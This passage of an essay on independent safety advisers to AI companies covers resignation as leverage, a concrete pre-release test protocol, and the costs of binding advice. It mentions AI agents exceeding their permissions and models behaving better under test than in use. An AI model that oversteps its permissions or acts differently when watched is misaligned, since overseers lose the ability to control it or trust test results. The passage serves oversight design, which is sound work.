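An adviser who resigns loses access, and the company can appoint someone more compliant. The historical evidence on resigning is mixed. General Johnson came to regret staying in office during the Vietnam War, but the resignations of three advisers over aducanumab didn't make the FDA withdraw its approval of the drug.

The best argument for resigning is that it requires a sacrifice, which gives outsiders reason to believe that the adviser's objection is serious. The council members who resigned after Nutt's dismissal helped turn it into a public dispute about scientific advice, and the new principles and protocol followed within about two years. However, Nutt's dismissal alone might have been enough to bring about these changes.

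Advisers can resign only once, so they should consider in advance what would make them resign. Five advisers who tell a chief executive that they will all leave if the company releases a model without answering their objection have more influence than five who leave one at a time afterwards, though this is conjecture. Making such a threat is easier for an outside professor than for an employee who needs the salary.

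### Rewriting a vague recommendation

"Test models adequately before release" is advice that any developer could accept. A company could test a model for an afternoon, decide that this was adequate, and claim to have complied. Suppose the advisers are worried about agents that exceed their permissions, the problem that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. They could write this instead:

| Part | Recommendation |
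|---|---|
| Owner | The head of safety runs the test. The chief executive decides on the release. |
| Test | The finished model attempts 300 new tasks in a sealed copy of an office network. Each task would be easier if the model broke a stated limit on its permissions. An outside evaluator writes the tasks. |
| Threshold | The company releases the model only if it breaks no limits. A chief executive who wants an exception gives the advisers written reasons before the release. |
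| Deadline | The company starts using the procedure within 90 days. The advisers receive each model's results at least 14 days before its release. |
| Check | The evaluator receives automatic logs of every attempt, including failed ones, and publishes the number of attempts and violations. |

To pass, a model must complete 300 tasks with zero violations. If a model breaks limits in 1% of such tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The test will therefore catch most models this unreliable. It will also fail some more reliable ones, since a model that breaks limits in 0.1% of tasks has a 26% chance of failing.

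The evaluator needs to see every attempt because a company could keep repeating the test until a model passes. A model with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14, even if nobody improves it.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that the model is safe. A model with a violation rate of 0.1% that does a million such tasks a day would break limits about 1,000 times daily. The model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. And advisers who all support "adequate" testing may disagree about whether 300 tasks are enough. That disagreement is worth having before the company adopts the recommendation, because otherwise its staff will have to settle it themselves.

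### When the advisers are wrong

If advisers had the power to delay releases, a company would have to act on their mistaken objections too. Suppose it plans 105 releases, five of them dangerous. The advisers object to four of the dangerous releases and ten of the 100 safe ones. If every objection causes a delay, the company delays 14 releases to stop four dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a delay, assuming the company uses the time to fix the problem.

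That calculation assumes that the chief executive would otherwise ignore all the advice. If the chief executive instead has good judgement, and would accept three of the four correct objections and only two of the ten mistaken ones, making the advice binding adds nine delays and stops just one more dangerous release. It is then worthwhile only if that release would do more than nine times as much harm as a delay. Binding advice is most valuable when leaders are bad at telling good objections from bad ones, or have strong reasons to ignore both.

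Delaying a model can harm people as well as reduce revenue. A model that the advisers wrongly hold back might have helped doctors or people who defend computer networks, and a less careful rival might release a similar one first. The people harmed by the delay didn't choose the advisers and can't remove them. Binding advice would also have prevented Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, which was reasonable given what he knew.

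A company could limit the delay by letting each hold lapse after 30 days unless the advisers produce new evidence. If they found nothing new, the delays from the ten mistaken objections would add up to at most 300 days across the 105 releases. If a problem took longer than 30 days to fix and the advisers had no new evidence, the decision would go back to the chief executive.
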